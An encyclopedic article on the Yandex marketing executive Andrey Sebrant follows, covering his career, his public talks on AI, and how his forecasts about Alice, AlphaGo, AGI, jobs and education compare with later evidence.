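# Andrey Sebrant on artificial intelligence and its future

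## Sebrant's career and the ways he reaches the public

Andrey Sebrant (Андрей Себрант) is a Russian marketing executive and former laser physicist who joined Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in 2004 and became its director of strategic marketing. He also explains artificial intelligence to Russian-speaking audiences in lectures and interviews, on a podcast, and on TechSparks, his technology channel on Telegram. He talks mostly about how capable machines have become, how they affect work and education, and whether people should fear them.

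Some terms come up constantly in these talks. Machine learning means building software that works out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is a machine-learning system made of many simple connected units; training adjusts the strength of the connections. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT runs on an LLM. Alice (Алиса), the voice assistant that Yandex launched in 2017, has also run on one since 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and some researchers think advanced AI poses one.

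### From laser physics to Yandex

In the late 1980s Sebrant was doing research in laser physics. He left the field to work on the internet when Russia still had hardly any. According to *Andrey Sebrant*, a speaker's biography for the industry congress Webit, he then ran marketing at GlasNet, one of the first Russian internet companies, edited the Russian pages of the American portal About.com, and oversaw production and strategic planning at a portal that Webit doesn't name but describes as the largest in Europe at the time. In 2002 he became editor-in-chief of the *Russian Journal of Internet Marketing*.

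Sebrant spent four years at Yandex as director of special projects in the marketing department, then became director of product marketing in 2008. According to Webit, the job covered strategic planning, product development and market research, as well as marketing that reached tens of millions of users.

Sources differ on his later title. ITMO.NEWS, the news service of ITMO University in St Petersburg, published two reports on a March 2023 meetup about ChatGPT. He is director of marketing services in one and director for strategic marketing in the other. The University of Belgrade (2024) also called him director of strategic marketing for Yandex when it announced his lecture on language models and robots for 25 October 2024, the latest date for which his position can be established. In July 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent company had completed the sale of its Russian business to a group of Russian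 investors.

The Belgrade notice also lists him as a professor at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, and as a candidate of physical and mathematical sciences, a Russian degree roughly equivalent to a PhD. Webcertain, a marketing agency that interviewed him for search marketers in *Discovering Opportunities In AI And Machine Learning*, calls him "a doctor of physics". This probably refers to the same degree, though in Russia "doctor of sciences" is a separate and higher one. He trained in physics and came to AI through the products of the company whose marketing he ran.

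### Speaking for Yandex before the AI boom

Sebrant was explaining Yandex to outsiders well before chatbots drew general interest to its technology. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, interviewed him as Yandex's director of product marketing, apparently in late 2015. Yandex then handled about half of Russia's search traffic. A good part of the interview concerns software that draws conclusions from the behaviour of millions of people, though the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" do not appear in it.

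When the interviewer asked about ratings, Sebrant answered that any ranking is a rating. Yandex's algorithms rate websites against a query, goods against a shopping search, and cars that might take an order through its taxi app. They rely heavily on what users do. Someone who visits a site from the results page and never returns to that query has in effect voted for the site. If they come straight back and try the next link, they probably didn't find what they wanted. Sebrant said Yandex combined hundreds of such factors and trusted them more than the stars and "like" buttons that people press on impulse. He made an exception for the film site KinoPoisk, where users think carefully about whether a film deserves three stars or four.

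This is a clear account of a technical matter for lay readers, and he has continued to give such accounts. The rest of the interview is closer to advocacy. He told RIAC that Yandex was "translocal", a word he borrowed from the company's co-founder Arkady Volozh, meaning that it used the same technology as Western companies but knew, for instance, that a Russian transport app must show the fixed-route minibuses. He said Europe had nothing to teach Yandex, since American companies had bought or driven out nearly everything there. He cited Turkey as a clear test of competitiveness, because Yandex had started there from nothing and won about 7 percent of the desktop search market against Google. That share shows that a newcomer could enter the market, but it is weak evidence that Yandex could compete with Google on equal terms abroad.

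Sebrant thought it natural to treat the personal data people entrusted to Yandex with the utmost responsibility, but he gave no detail of what that involved. The company had run an e-mail service for about fifteen years, at first with no data-protection law to follow. Outside researchers had made little use of the data, and he blamed the sociologists and economists, who he said had no idea how much of it Yandex held. When the interviewer asked whether Yandex planned to offer its services to the Chinese, he replied, "We don't really like to talk about our plans."

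He said more about why an internet company teaches. Yandex's courses served three groups, he said. The first was people it hoped to hire, for whom it ran the Yandex School of Data Analysis. He argued that skilled specialists will leave the country if they have no community of equals nearby. The second was advertisers, hundreds of thousands of mostly small and medium-sized businesses, because customers who don't understand the product buy the wrong thing, get upset and never come back. The third was the programmers and webmasters who build on Yandex's tools. Sebrant was describing company programmes, not his own appearances, but several of his later audiences closely match these groups, including technical students at ITMO and search marketers at Webcertain.

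### Lectures, interviews, the podcast and Telegram

The English-language sources for Sebrant's remarks on AI date from about 2017 to 2024. Most come from ITMO.NEWS, which translates from Russian, so the wording of his remarks there is partly the translator's.

A lecture that ITMO.NEWS reported on in about 2017 gives a fair idea of how he works with a live audience. He moved quickly between familiar examples: a magazine cover that wrote off the combustion engine, small children who learn a language without grammar lessons, and the self-learning systems that check a card payment in the moment before approval. He used the last example to point out that people who worry about a future with AI already use it daily. He closed with a short set of rules for "survival" in a changing labour market. He also used the lecture to showcase his employer's work. He described how two Yandex analysts, Ivan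 Yamschikov and Alexei Tikhonov, had come up with the idea of an album with lyrics by a neural network, and how a newer Yandex network had composed a melody in the style of Alexander Scriabin. He presented this work as direct proof that machines are people's partners in intellectual activity.

For the 2023 meetup, ITMO invited its students, graduates and staff to submit uses for machine learning, ChatGPT in particular, and received more than 80 applications. The best entrants presented their projects on 28 March to several dozen students and developers, with a livestream in Russian. Sebrant moderated, and Alexander Krainov, another Yandex director, did most of the explaining. Krainov was in charge of developing the company's AI technologies.

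Sebrant faces more pressure in press interviews, at least when the interviewer has opinions. After a student lecture in about early 2018, he talked to ITMO.NEWS at length about medical data, distrust of algorithms, and Alice. Around 2021, another ITMO.NEWS interviewer, a historian who had listened to his podcast, challenged one of its predictions with examples from earlier technological revolutions. The Webcertain interview, for people who plan and buy search advertising, covered the opportunities AI gave them and the risks of adopting it.

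Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS that he started the podcast out of irritation. Other podcasters kept inviting him and asking the same things, such as when robots would enslave humanity or how a driverless Yandex car would solve the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom to let die in an unavoidable accident. This was fun at first, but it began to annoy him, and he concluded that if he wanted a conversation worth having he would have to host it himself. He answered "Damned if I know" when the interviewer suggested that he might have had a loftier motive, like that of the "progressors" in the novels of Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, who come from an advanced civilisation to pull up backward ones.

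He mostly improvises. If he doesn't know a guest well he reads up a little beforehand, but he brings no plan, because he thinks nobody prepares a strategy for talking to an interesting stranger. He carries a recorder and a couple of microphones in a backpack. He considers a studio overkill, just as a smartphone is enough for a good photograph. His guests come from well outside the software industry. One was Dimitri Ozerkov, who headed the contemporary art department of the Hermitage Museum and also taught at ITMO. Another was the ITMO engineer Alexandr Kapitonov, who calls himself a progressor, a label Sebrant wanted to ask him about. Sebrant has recorded at least one episode in front of an audience. In another he predicted which everyday objects would vanish within twenty years, including keyrings. These conversations are lively and quotable, but a forecast he makes during one probably reflects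 less thought than one he prepared for a lecture.

TechSparks is Sebrant's Russian-language Telegram channel about technology in general. He posts directly to subscribers, without a guest or an interviewer. When ITMO.NEWS asked him what technology was changing in the structure of the world, he said it was redistributing power. In his account, the media used to control who could address the public, but Donald Trump bypassed them with a Twitter account, and anyone can now reach millions of subscribers through such channels. Sebrant did not dwell on the drawback, which is that the media also used to check claims. On TechSparks, he decides whether anyone checks a claim before it is posted.

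### Inside knowledge and a commercial interest

In the 2017 lecture, Sebrant gave a reason for listening to people like him. He said that forecasts about society usually fail, but that employees of technology companies do better than most because they know which projects their own firms and their competitors already have under way. His 2018 conversation with ITMO.NEWS gives this some support, since it contains details that an outsider would have struggled to supply. Alice at that time had two modes, a "chatterbox" that mostly goofed around and a duller one that ran searches, and Yandex planned to merge them. Users complained that Alice was insolent, which he attributed to the online conversations from which the system had learned to speak.

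The argument has limits, though. Knowing what is in development helps predict what companies will release, but it helps much less in predicting how millions of people will respond, and most of his predictions about work and society depend on that response. A serving executive also can't publish the most useful part of what he knows, as his answer to RIAC about China illustrates. His knowledge of the technology comes from working alongside the engineers, and at the 2023 meetup Krainov, not Sebrant, spoke for them.

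His employer also gains when the public accepts AI. Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS that many organisations, "including us", had long ago begun replacing call-centre operators with robots. One of his examples was Elena, an automated consultant that the phone company Megafon had built on Yandex technology. On its website for advertisers, Yandex promotes an interview with him about AI and the opportunities it offers businesses, next to interviews with its head of international mobile sales and the head of its web-analytics service. In May 2023, less than two months after the ITMO meetup, Yandex added its own language model, YandexGPT, to Alice. It advertised that the assistant could now write and brainstorm "nearly as effectively as a human expert", but warned that it might make factual errors.

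Yandex's need for people to use its AI has grown since then. In July 2026 it gathered its teams into a single structure around Alice AI, according to *«Яндекс» объединяет команды вокруг «Алисы AI» и назначает нового руководителя «Поиска»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews. In the third quarter its revenue rose 12 percent year on year, but earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in its personal services segment fell 46 percent. CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыкой* (2026), which reported these results, attributes the fall to spending on AI and, in its headline, music.

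Most of the English record comes from ITMO.NEWS, the news service of a university that runs a joint online master's programme with Sebrant's employer, Yandex. Krainov heads the programme. A university is unlikely to look for its partner's failures, though that is no reason to think ITMO.NEWS misreports Sebrant, and its historian did argue back.

Sebrant has also often said things that did not help Yandex. In 2018 he told ITMO.NEWS that Alice lost track of what a user had said about ten turns earlier, that the company lacked the computing power to fix this, and that he saw no way to build, within two years, an assistant that adapted to each user. Around 2021 he complained to the same outlet that most startups had become financial instruments that solved no problem for any user. Asked whether the business still had a place for romance, he said it no longer had a place for sense.

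## How far machines have come: from AlphaGo to language models and AGI

In the lecture that ITMO.NEWS reported in about 2017, Sebrant argued that people underrate machines because they can't imagine one doing intellectual work. His main example was Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. By his account, staff at *Wired* and the *Wall Street Journal* claimed in 2014 that a machine would need at least ten years to win at Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players. It won four of the five games, losing only the fourth, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Wikipedia's article on the match.

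Sebrant used the story to support his view that technology workers forecast better than outsiders, particularly humanities scholars. He thought outsiders go wrong because they still see a computer as a device that carries out written instructions, when newer machines learn from examples, much as a child picks up a language. He also saw a one-way trend throughout history, with machines steadily taking over activities that people considered exclusively human.

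### Who saw AlphaGo coming

The Go story supports the claim about insiders less well than Sebrant needs. In July 2014, three researchers behind Fuego, a leading Go program, set out their expectations in *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014). They explained why the method that had worked for chess failed in Go. A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, then scores the resulting positions with a formula that mostly adds up the value of the pieces. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess. Nobody had a good scoring formula for Go either, because the value of a stone depends on all the others.

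Their solution was to replace position scoring with random play. Fuego repeatedly played random legal moves for both sides until the game ended, and favoured the moves that most often led to a win. In 2009 it beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small nine-by-nine board. On the full board another program, Crazy Stone, still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a top professional. Schaeffer and colleagues admitted that progress had slowed and believed that programs would "eventually" play as well as the grand masters, but they gave no year.

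AlphaGo succeeded twenty months later, partly by restoring what they had thrown out. It kept the tree search but used neural networks, trained on human games and games against themselves, to suggest moves and judge positions. It would be unfair to call the forecast of "eventually" wrong, but it gave no indication of how soon this would happen.

The people with useful advance knowledge of AlphaGo worked on the project. Silver and Hassabis (2016) introduced DeepMind's program to the public in *AlphaGo*, six weeks before the match. Insiders do have the advantage Sebrant described, but it is limited to one company's employees and one product. Sebrant worked at Yandex and had no more inside knowledge of AlphaGo than anyone at *Wired*.

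His claim about speed was better supported. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968 and AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, to May 2017. Programs took more than four decades to reach the level of a strong amateur, then about three more years to pass the best human.

Broader tests of insiders' foresight give Sebrant partial support. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, made up of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains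 that both groups underestimated how well LLMs would score on standard tests, the superforecasters by more. According to the institute's figures, superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and even the experts had thought them unlikely, at 24.6 percent.

In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, and they seem to have judged the pace well. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 retrospective in Asterisk, called the broadest summary of their forecasts "just right".

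These were surveys of specialists, whereas a listener who relies on Sebrant alone is relying on one bullish expert. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) reported a Brier score of 0.22. The score is the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, so zero is perfect and saying "fifty-fifty" every time earns 0.25. Brundage was less accurate where he had relied on talks with a few bullish experts.

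### Learning a language without the grammar

Sebrant compared machines to children to remove the mystery from machine learning. Small children play with friends, listen to cartoons and read graffiti, and after a while they speak, though nobody has taught them tenses or conjugations. Adults insist on theory before practice, which Sebrant considered a mistake, and they assume that a machine needs theory too. Since a child can't explain how the language works, he saw nothing unnatural in a machine that does a task without understanding how. He later applied this point to black boxes.

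This was a good guide to where the field was going. An LLM learns to produce grammatical sentences from text alone, without being taught grammar. Few people in a lay audience in 2017 would have expected this method to take machines as far as it has.

The comparison is weaker on how much teaching the machine needs. A child learns to talk from millions of words, many of them from people who answer back, while a large model is trained on trillions. Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS in 2018 that machine learning requires large amounts of data on failures as well as successes, which is closer to learning from thousands of corrected exercises than from overheard cartoons. His example was a medical system that learns from cardiograms. The cardiograms would be useless without records showing which treatment each patient had and whether the patient recovered in the long run, and most cardiograms were still on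 paper.

### Machines as partners, and the price of a portrait

Sebrant drew his evidence that machines had become "equal partners" in intellectual activity from art. The Yandex analysts' album, *404*, had lyrics by a neural network that could imitate a given songwriter's style. Their band's name, Neyronnaya Oborona ("Neural Defence"), plays on that of the Siberian punk group Grazhdanskaya Oborona ("Civil Defence"). A year later, Yandex extended the same idea to music with a melody in the style of Scriabin.

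Both imitate a particular artist. People chose whom to imitate and decided that the results were worth releasing, so "equal" is an exaggeration. Sebrant's partial answer was that the popular picture of a human master and a machine servant is false, because people, unlike machines, can't comprehend the amount of data around them. But this only shows that machines, like telescopes, can do something people can't, which doesn't make them equals.

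Russian public figures were still making this kind of objection in 2026. In June, Vesti.ru quoted the Duma deputy Anatoly Wasserman as saying that artificial intelligence does not yet exist and that there are only "imitators of intelligence". In October, Moskva 24 reported that Elena Yampolskaya, a former head of the Duma's culture committee, had called a neural network's version of the second volume of Gogol's *Dead Souls* a "naive attempt" at his style. Wasserman's phrase largely fits *404*, but it is a weaker objection to AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol whether or not its way of choosing moves is called intelligence. The argument about art continues because a song in the style of a dead composer, unlike a game of Go, has no winner.

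In a lecture given around early 2019, also reported by ITMO.NEWS, Sebrant cited an auction sale as evidence that a machine's work can count as art. A French team of three called Obvious had offered a machine-made picture, *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, through Christie's. He said that none of the three could draw, that one was an adequate programmer and the other two were talented marketers, and that they had meant the project as a joke. Christie's experts estimated the portrait at about $7,000, and it sold for $432,500. Sebrant said he had always been taught to experiment and trusted experimental proof over press releases, and he treated the sale as such proof. He said that something gets the label of art once auctions start to sell it and galleries to show it, and that AI seemed to have passed "the first part of that test".

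The price shows that at least two bidders wanted the portrait far more than the experts had expected, since bidding stops when the competition drops out. If art is whatever the art market treats as art, the sale counts, and Sebrant claimed only half a pass. But the sale is little evidence of creativity, because the buyer may have paid for the image, the story behind it, or the chance to own an early example, and one sale can't separate these. A proper experiment would need a control, such as selling the same picture without mentioning AI, or selling a tenth portrait of the kind after the novelty had worn off.

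Sebrant nearly conceded this. He remarked that large sums were now going to people who may not be able to draw "but know how to sell", and he then used the portrait as a lesson in what makes a product successful. On that reading, much of the talent belonged to the two marketers.

### What became of the Alice forecasts

Sebrant's 2018 forecasts about Alice are easier to check, and they are a fair test of whether insiders forecast better because Alice is his own company's product. ITMO.NEWS asked him when machines would understand context as well as words, and he said it would take years and happen in stages. If a user asked Alice to find her husband, chatted for a while about fishing and then asked about the husband again, Alice would answer the last question with no memory of the first. He said Yandex already knew how to make one Alice that everyone would like in a year or two, but 50 million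 personal versions would take longer.

Sebrant had talked of merging Alice's two modes so smoothly that nobody would notice the difference. Five years later, in May 2023, Yandex connected Alice to YandexGPT, but users still had to say "Alice, let's get creative!" to reach the new feature. In April 2024 Yandex launched Neuro, which combined its search engine with an LLM, took follow-up questions and adapted its answers to the conversation. YandexGPT 4, released that October, could handle about 60 pages of text, up to four times as much as before.

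On 28 October 2025 Yandex introduced Alice AI, a single chat system for almost any task. The company's *Alice, what's new?* describes most of the personal features as still to come. Alice AI would "soon" remember a user's schedule, send reminders and keep notes in a section called "My Memory". Agents, programs that carry out a job in several steps, would book restaurant tables and fill in forms, leaving the user to confirm the details. More than seven years after Sebrant's interview, Yandex had only partly delivered an assistant that kept track of each user's life.

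Both of his cautious forecasts held up, but they were fairly safe, since an executive who knows that the company isn't building something can confidently say it won't appear within two years. The promise of an Alice to everyone's liking is too vague to judge. He was less accurate in blaming the context problem entirely on a lack of computing power. More hardware did help, but so did the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers had published in 2017 and that lets a model relate each word to others far back in the text. He also did not tell ITMO.NEWS that one general language model might take over many of the jobs Yandex was then engineering separately.

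### ChatGPT, robots and AGI

At the March 2023 meetup, Sebrant said surprisingly little about what ChatGPT could do. ITMO.NEWS reports his observation that the excitement had lasted for months after the release, and a remark about jobs. His colleague Krainov made the bold forecast that within a year ChatGPT's abilities would no longer surprise anyone, and that its effect on people's lives would match that of the internet. In his technical explanation, Krainov said that OpenAI was the first to let users simply explain to a model what they wanted, and that this had taken a great deal of work by text editors.

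By October 2024 Sebrant was directing attention away from chatbots. The abstract of his lecture at the University of Belgrade calls the competition between powerful LLMs "captivating" but emphasizes less visible developments more: AI inside search, image editing and operating systems, and AI in robots. It describes "artificial general robotics" as just as exciting a goal as AGI. This nonstandard term presumably means robots that could do most kinds of physical work. The two goals may not be equally close. Asterisk noted in 2023 that AI had begun to write high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry.

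In the English versions of his talks and interviews, Sebrant gives no date for AGI and doesn't discuss YandexGPT or the models of 2025 and 2026. Around 2021, he said in ITMO.NEWS's *On podcasts and “progressorship”* that "we don't know what will happen next," and that no thinker of the feudal age could have described developed capitalism. This fits his not giving a date for AGI, though he was talking about society rather than machines. The remark is hard to reconcile with his 2017 claim that technology workers forecast social change better than other people do.

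Researchers who do name dates have had to revise them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. If Sebrant had named a date in 2018, he would probably have had to revise it too.

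His general expectation has held up better, except that progress came faster than he expected. ITMO.NEWS reported him as saying in the 2017 lecture that activities requiring intuition or creativity were "slowly but surely" becoming accessible to algorithms. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Partner" was an overstatement for a network that wrote song lyrics on request, but it suits a system that can complete a day's work, though the person who requested the work may then be more of a client than a partner.

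## Work, education and who keeps up

In the 2017 lecture in which he called machines people's partners, Sebrant said that an algorithm works alongside a person if the task needs a good deal of creativity and replaces the person if it needs none, according to ITMO.NEWS's paraphrase. He thought two kinds of job were safer than the rest. New occupations are safer because a machine has to learn from someone, and nobody has done the work yet. Jobs that rely on emotional intelligence, such as those of psychologists and nannies, are safer because negative emotions need more than "a gentle pat".

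His four rules for "survival" build on this. People should be ready to retrain throughout their lives, since many occupations will not last a lifetime. They should excel in teams of creative people and creative machines. They should know how to teach algorithms as well as people. And they need the courage to delegate to machines and the wisdom to see which tasks suit machines and which suit people. He listed industries that were changing fast, including medicine, farming and transport, but warned his audience not to assume they could "dwell until retirement" in the others.

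The rule about teaching algorithms has held up well. Anastasia Cherkesova reported in *Яндекс привлечёт до 1000 специалистов по обучению ИИ* that Yandex would recruit up to 1,000 specialists by the end of 2026 to teach its AI finance, medicine and engineering. The plan also shows that a profession may protect its members only briefly, because these specialists supply the examples from which a machine could learn their work.

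The creativity rule has done less well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writing jobs on one freelance platform fell by 2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. Much freelance writing is routine, so the rule may only need a more precise definition of creativity. But it also fails for manual jobs that need little creativity and that AI has hardly touched.

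In *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России*, the labour economist Rostislav Kapelyushnikov (2026) estimated how exposed Russian jobs are to generative AI. He applied scores that researchers had drawn up for the International Labour Organization, which rate how far generative AI could do each task in an occupation, to Russian employment data from 2019. About 75 percent of office clerks were in highly exposed occupations, compared with almost no unskilled labourers or skilled manual workers. In these figures, exposure depends on whether work is done at a desk or is physical, and has little to do with creativity.

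### From the call centre to the firm without staff

In a 2018 interview, ITMO.NEWS cited a McKinsey forecast that up to 800 million people might lose their jobs by 2030, and asked Sebrant how anyone could persuade them to retrain. He suggested using examples, such as that of call-centre operators. He said their job was boring and already being taken over by robots, and that he had never met anyone who had dreamed of it as a child. They could become drone operators, which he thought might be far more exciting. He said that flying drones required no special skills and that retraining would take a couple of months.

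Sebrant did not say how many drone operators the world would need. If a job takes two months to learn and needs no special skills, many people can compete for it. By his own rule, the job is also vulnerable to automation, since flying a fixed route takes little creativity and each flight produces data a machine can learn from.

Sebrant was right that call-centre work was vulnerable. Kapelyushnikov classed 95 percent of customer-service clerks, who include call-centre staff, as working in highly exposed occupations. But replacement seems to have been slower than Sebrant implied. In June 2025 Tigran Khudaverdyan of Yandex was still forecasting that neural networks would learn within five years to phone kindergartens or deal with a car dealer's customers, according to www1.ru's *AI Will Replace Humans in Simple Tasks Within the Next Five Years* (2025).

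*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers more productive, with the largest gains among novices and less skilled workers. The researchers thought the assistant was partly passing on the habits of the best workers. AI therefore helped people in a job that Sebrant had expected it to take over, though a firm may need fewer agents if each one handles more calls.

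A year later, in the lecture of around early 2019, he went much further. He described the popular picture of a "company of the future" in which sensors record everything, data scientists turn the records into reports, managers decide what to do, and programmers write the new code. He argued that machine learning makes the data scientists, managers and programmers unnecessary, at least if their work is fairly monotonous and they make decisions from data. He admitted to ITMO.NEWS readers that no such company existed, and blamed psychology. He said that it is hard to call a computer into the office and tell it what it did wrong, and that bosses are reluctant to hire anyone more capable than themselves.

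Psychology can't be the whole explanation, because Sebrant himself said in 2018 that many fields lacked the data to train a machine. Kapelyushnikov's figures also differ across Sebrant's list of redundant staff. In those figures, 90 percent of IT specialists and 76 percent of business and administration specialists work in highly exposed occupations, but no managers do. However, these scores measure what AI can do with today's tasks, not whether a reorganised firm would still need managers. Around 2021, Sebrant predicted on his podcast that technology would help get rid of minor managers who only watch others work. The historian interviewing him objected that supervisors had outlived every technological revolution since the wheel. Sebrant answered that society had never rolled back, which doesn't explain why supervisors would disappear this time.

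A talk to the computer science faculty of the Higher School of Economics in June 2026 gives a less drastic picture for data scientists. The speaker in *Чему я учу как преподаватель* (2026) teaches classic data science but, as a manager, still wants to hire people, though as production engineers, developers of AI tools and competent users of AI products, and can't find graduates ready for those roles.

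### What happened to the farmers

The same historian told Sebrant that every new delivery app was said to wipe out ten nearby food stalls. He replied that critics had been saying such things for hundreds of years. He told ITMO.NEWS that 80 percent of the population once worked to feed the country, while in developed countries the figure is now under 10 percent, and they export food as well. He said some people took to drink when machines replaced horses, but he was sure that those who moved to the cities lived richer and more interesting lives than their ancestors who ploughed. He said some people would also lose their small shops, though not overnight, and their children might see shopkeeping as we now see ploughing from dawn.

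The history is broadly right, but the comparison may not carry over. Displaced farmers went to factories, and later to shops and offices, because machines couldn't yet do the work there. AI is now taking over work in offices. If engineers also build the general-purpose robots that excited Sebrant in 2024, it's hard to say where people would work next. Horses are an awkward detail in his story because they found no new occupation when the tractor arrived. His remark about the shopkeepers' children is also a concession, because it places the benefit in the next generation.

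Optimists reply that cheaper production creates new demand, which creates jobs, so people don't need to find work that machines can't do. Arkadiy Dobkin (2026), the founder of the software company EPAM, made this case in a post that Nasha Niva translated. He recalled a forecast from the early 1990s of "mass unemployment among American programmers" by the end of the decade, and argued that the real revolution would come from new categories of work. His co-founder Leonid Lozner was gloomier in Nasha Niva's *Many people will become unnecessary*, where he spoke of a "kill-zone" for young specialists.

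*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models the question mathematically, with AI systems applying for vacancies alongside people. People lost jobs at every price of AI that the researchers tried. They lost fewer when AI was much cheaper than human labour, because cheap AI made firms expand, and expanding firms hired people too. When AI cost about as much as a person, firms stopped dismissing staff, and the whole loss came from people they didn't hire. New demand did create jobs in the model, as optimists argue, but not enough to offset the loss, and it can create them only as long as growing firms have some use for people.

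Observers in Russia disagree about whether the new categories of work are appearing. The newspaper *Vedomosti*, in *ИИ решает в кадрах* (2026), expected most new specialities to emerge in IT. HSE University's *Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) reported on a panel that concluded AI was transforming existing professions, not creating new ones. If the panel is right, few people will find the first kind of safer job that Sebrant describes.

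### Replaced by a colleague

Sebrant was more reassuring about firms at the 2023 meetup than in 2019. He said every high-tech company he visited still employed people, and when workers were replaced, it was "not by robots, but by their own teammates" who had grasped the new technology a little faster. He said anyone who wanted to stay in demand had to adapt quickly. ITMO.NEWS added its own example of a new job, the prompt engineer, who knows how to phrase requests to a neural network.

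The 2023 remark fits his rules about retraining and delegating to machines, but it fits poorly with the firm described in the 2019 lecture. An employee who learns the new tools gains little if the firm no longer needs the department. Both can be true if the remark describes firms as they are and the lecture describes where they are heading, but then adapting quickly protects a worker only for a while. Even in the short run, the remark is less reassuring than it sounds, because the firm has still cut a job if one colleague with a chatbot takes over the work of two.

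The best-known evidence shows young workers faring worse than older ones in the occupations most exposed to AI, which one wouldn't expect if speed with new tools decided who kept a job. It comes from American payroll records studied by a group led by Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of a book that Sebrant had recommended to his 2019 audience. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives the group's latest results. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 19 percent relative to the less exposed ones. In data up to July 2025, the gap had been 15 percent. Experience seems to have protected people more than quickness did, though the study compares occupations and ages and doesn't record who used the tools.

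Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Chandar, who used a different American survey and found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the decline to before ChatGPT's release. The European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-standing skills mismatch. American employers planned to hire 5.6 percent more graduates from the class of 2026. However, a general slowdown can't easily explain why workers in exposed jobs did worse than others of the same age, and the widening gap makes an effect of AI more likely.

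In the survey behind *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), most managers expected AI to make no difference to their hiring over the next two years. But 31.3 percent expected to hire fewer beginners because of it, compared with 5.5 percent who expected to hire more.

Mass unemployment has not arrived, and Sebrant was right that firms still employ people. Kapelyushnikov calls fears of mass unemployment in Russia groundless alarmism, but his estimate that AI could fully automate fewer than 1 percent of Russian jobs deserves less trust, because it uses scores that researchers compiled with the help of GPT-4o, a model far weaker than the agents of late 2026.

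### Psychologists, nannies and chatbots

The other kind of job Sebrant considers safer looks well protected in the employment figures. Kapelyushnikov found that only 6.8 percent of jobs in Russian health and social care, and 4.7 percent in education, were highly exposed to AI. These figures reflect the tasks in these jobs more than the feelings involved. For example, a nanny would still have to be in the room to lift a child, even if AI could understand children.

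Psychologists are a better test, because much of their work is talk. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of messages and found that 1.9 percent concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share comes to some 340 million a week. Many people will take an emotional problem to a machine, which Sebrant's rule does not account for. The figure does not show that psychologists have lost clients, because some of these users would never have paid for a session and others may also see a psychologist.

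### Textbooks, startups and a second field

Sebrant's views on education follow from his first rule, that people must keep retraining. Several of the ideas he passes on are other people's, and he usually says so. In 2018 he credited Microsoft with the idea that employers would most want people with a second speciality unrelated to their first, such as a programmer who had also studied art history. He agreed, and added that social skills matter because serious work needs a team, and a team will do without a brilliant coder whom nobody can stand. He thought a good programmer who also plays the guitar well would be better liked than one who only programs.

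Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said in 2026 that the main shortage was of people who combine AI with expertise in a field such as construction, medicine or logistics, according to www1.ru's *The most sought-after AI specialists were named at Sberbank* (2026). This supports learning a second field, though his examples are all more practical than art history.

In 2019 Sebrant cited Bill and Melinda Gates, who had listed textbooks becoming obsolete among the surprises of 2018. He added his own criticism of exams, which test how well students have absorbed what a teacher gave them. He called this "absolute baloney" in modern life. He said startups and team projects were better preparation, while universities mainly supplied discipline and useful acquaintances. Around 2021 he praised programmes that accept a startup as a thesis, because the student has already shown an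 ability to solve practical problems. He acknowledged that a university can't use a startup to grade particular subjects. He expected no deep change until other kinds of training began to take applicants away from universities.

Sebrant's employer, Yandex, still supports exams, and its YandexGPT model now sets personalised tasks for pupils preparing for the state exam in computer science. A certificate from Yandex (2023) shows that the company named Sebrant programme director of its 2023 education conference. In the same ITMO.NEWS article, Daria Kozlova, who holds posts at both ITMO and Yandex, acknowledged the risk that students will stop learning if neural networks supply the answers. That risk strengthens the case for some exams, since a supervised exam is among the few ways left to find out what a student can do alone. The data-science lecturer of 2026 also kept one part of the traditional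 syllabus, saying that probability, statistics, optimisation and linear algebra remain the basis of any work with machine learning.

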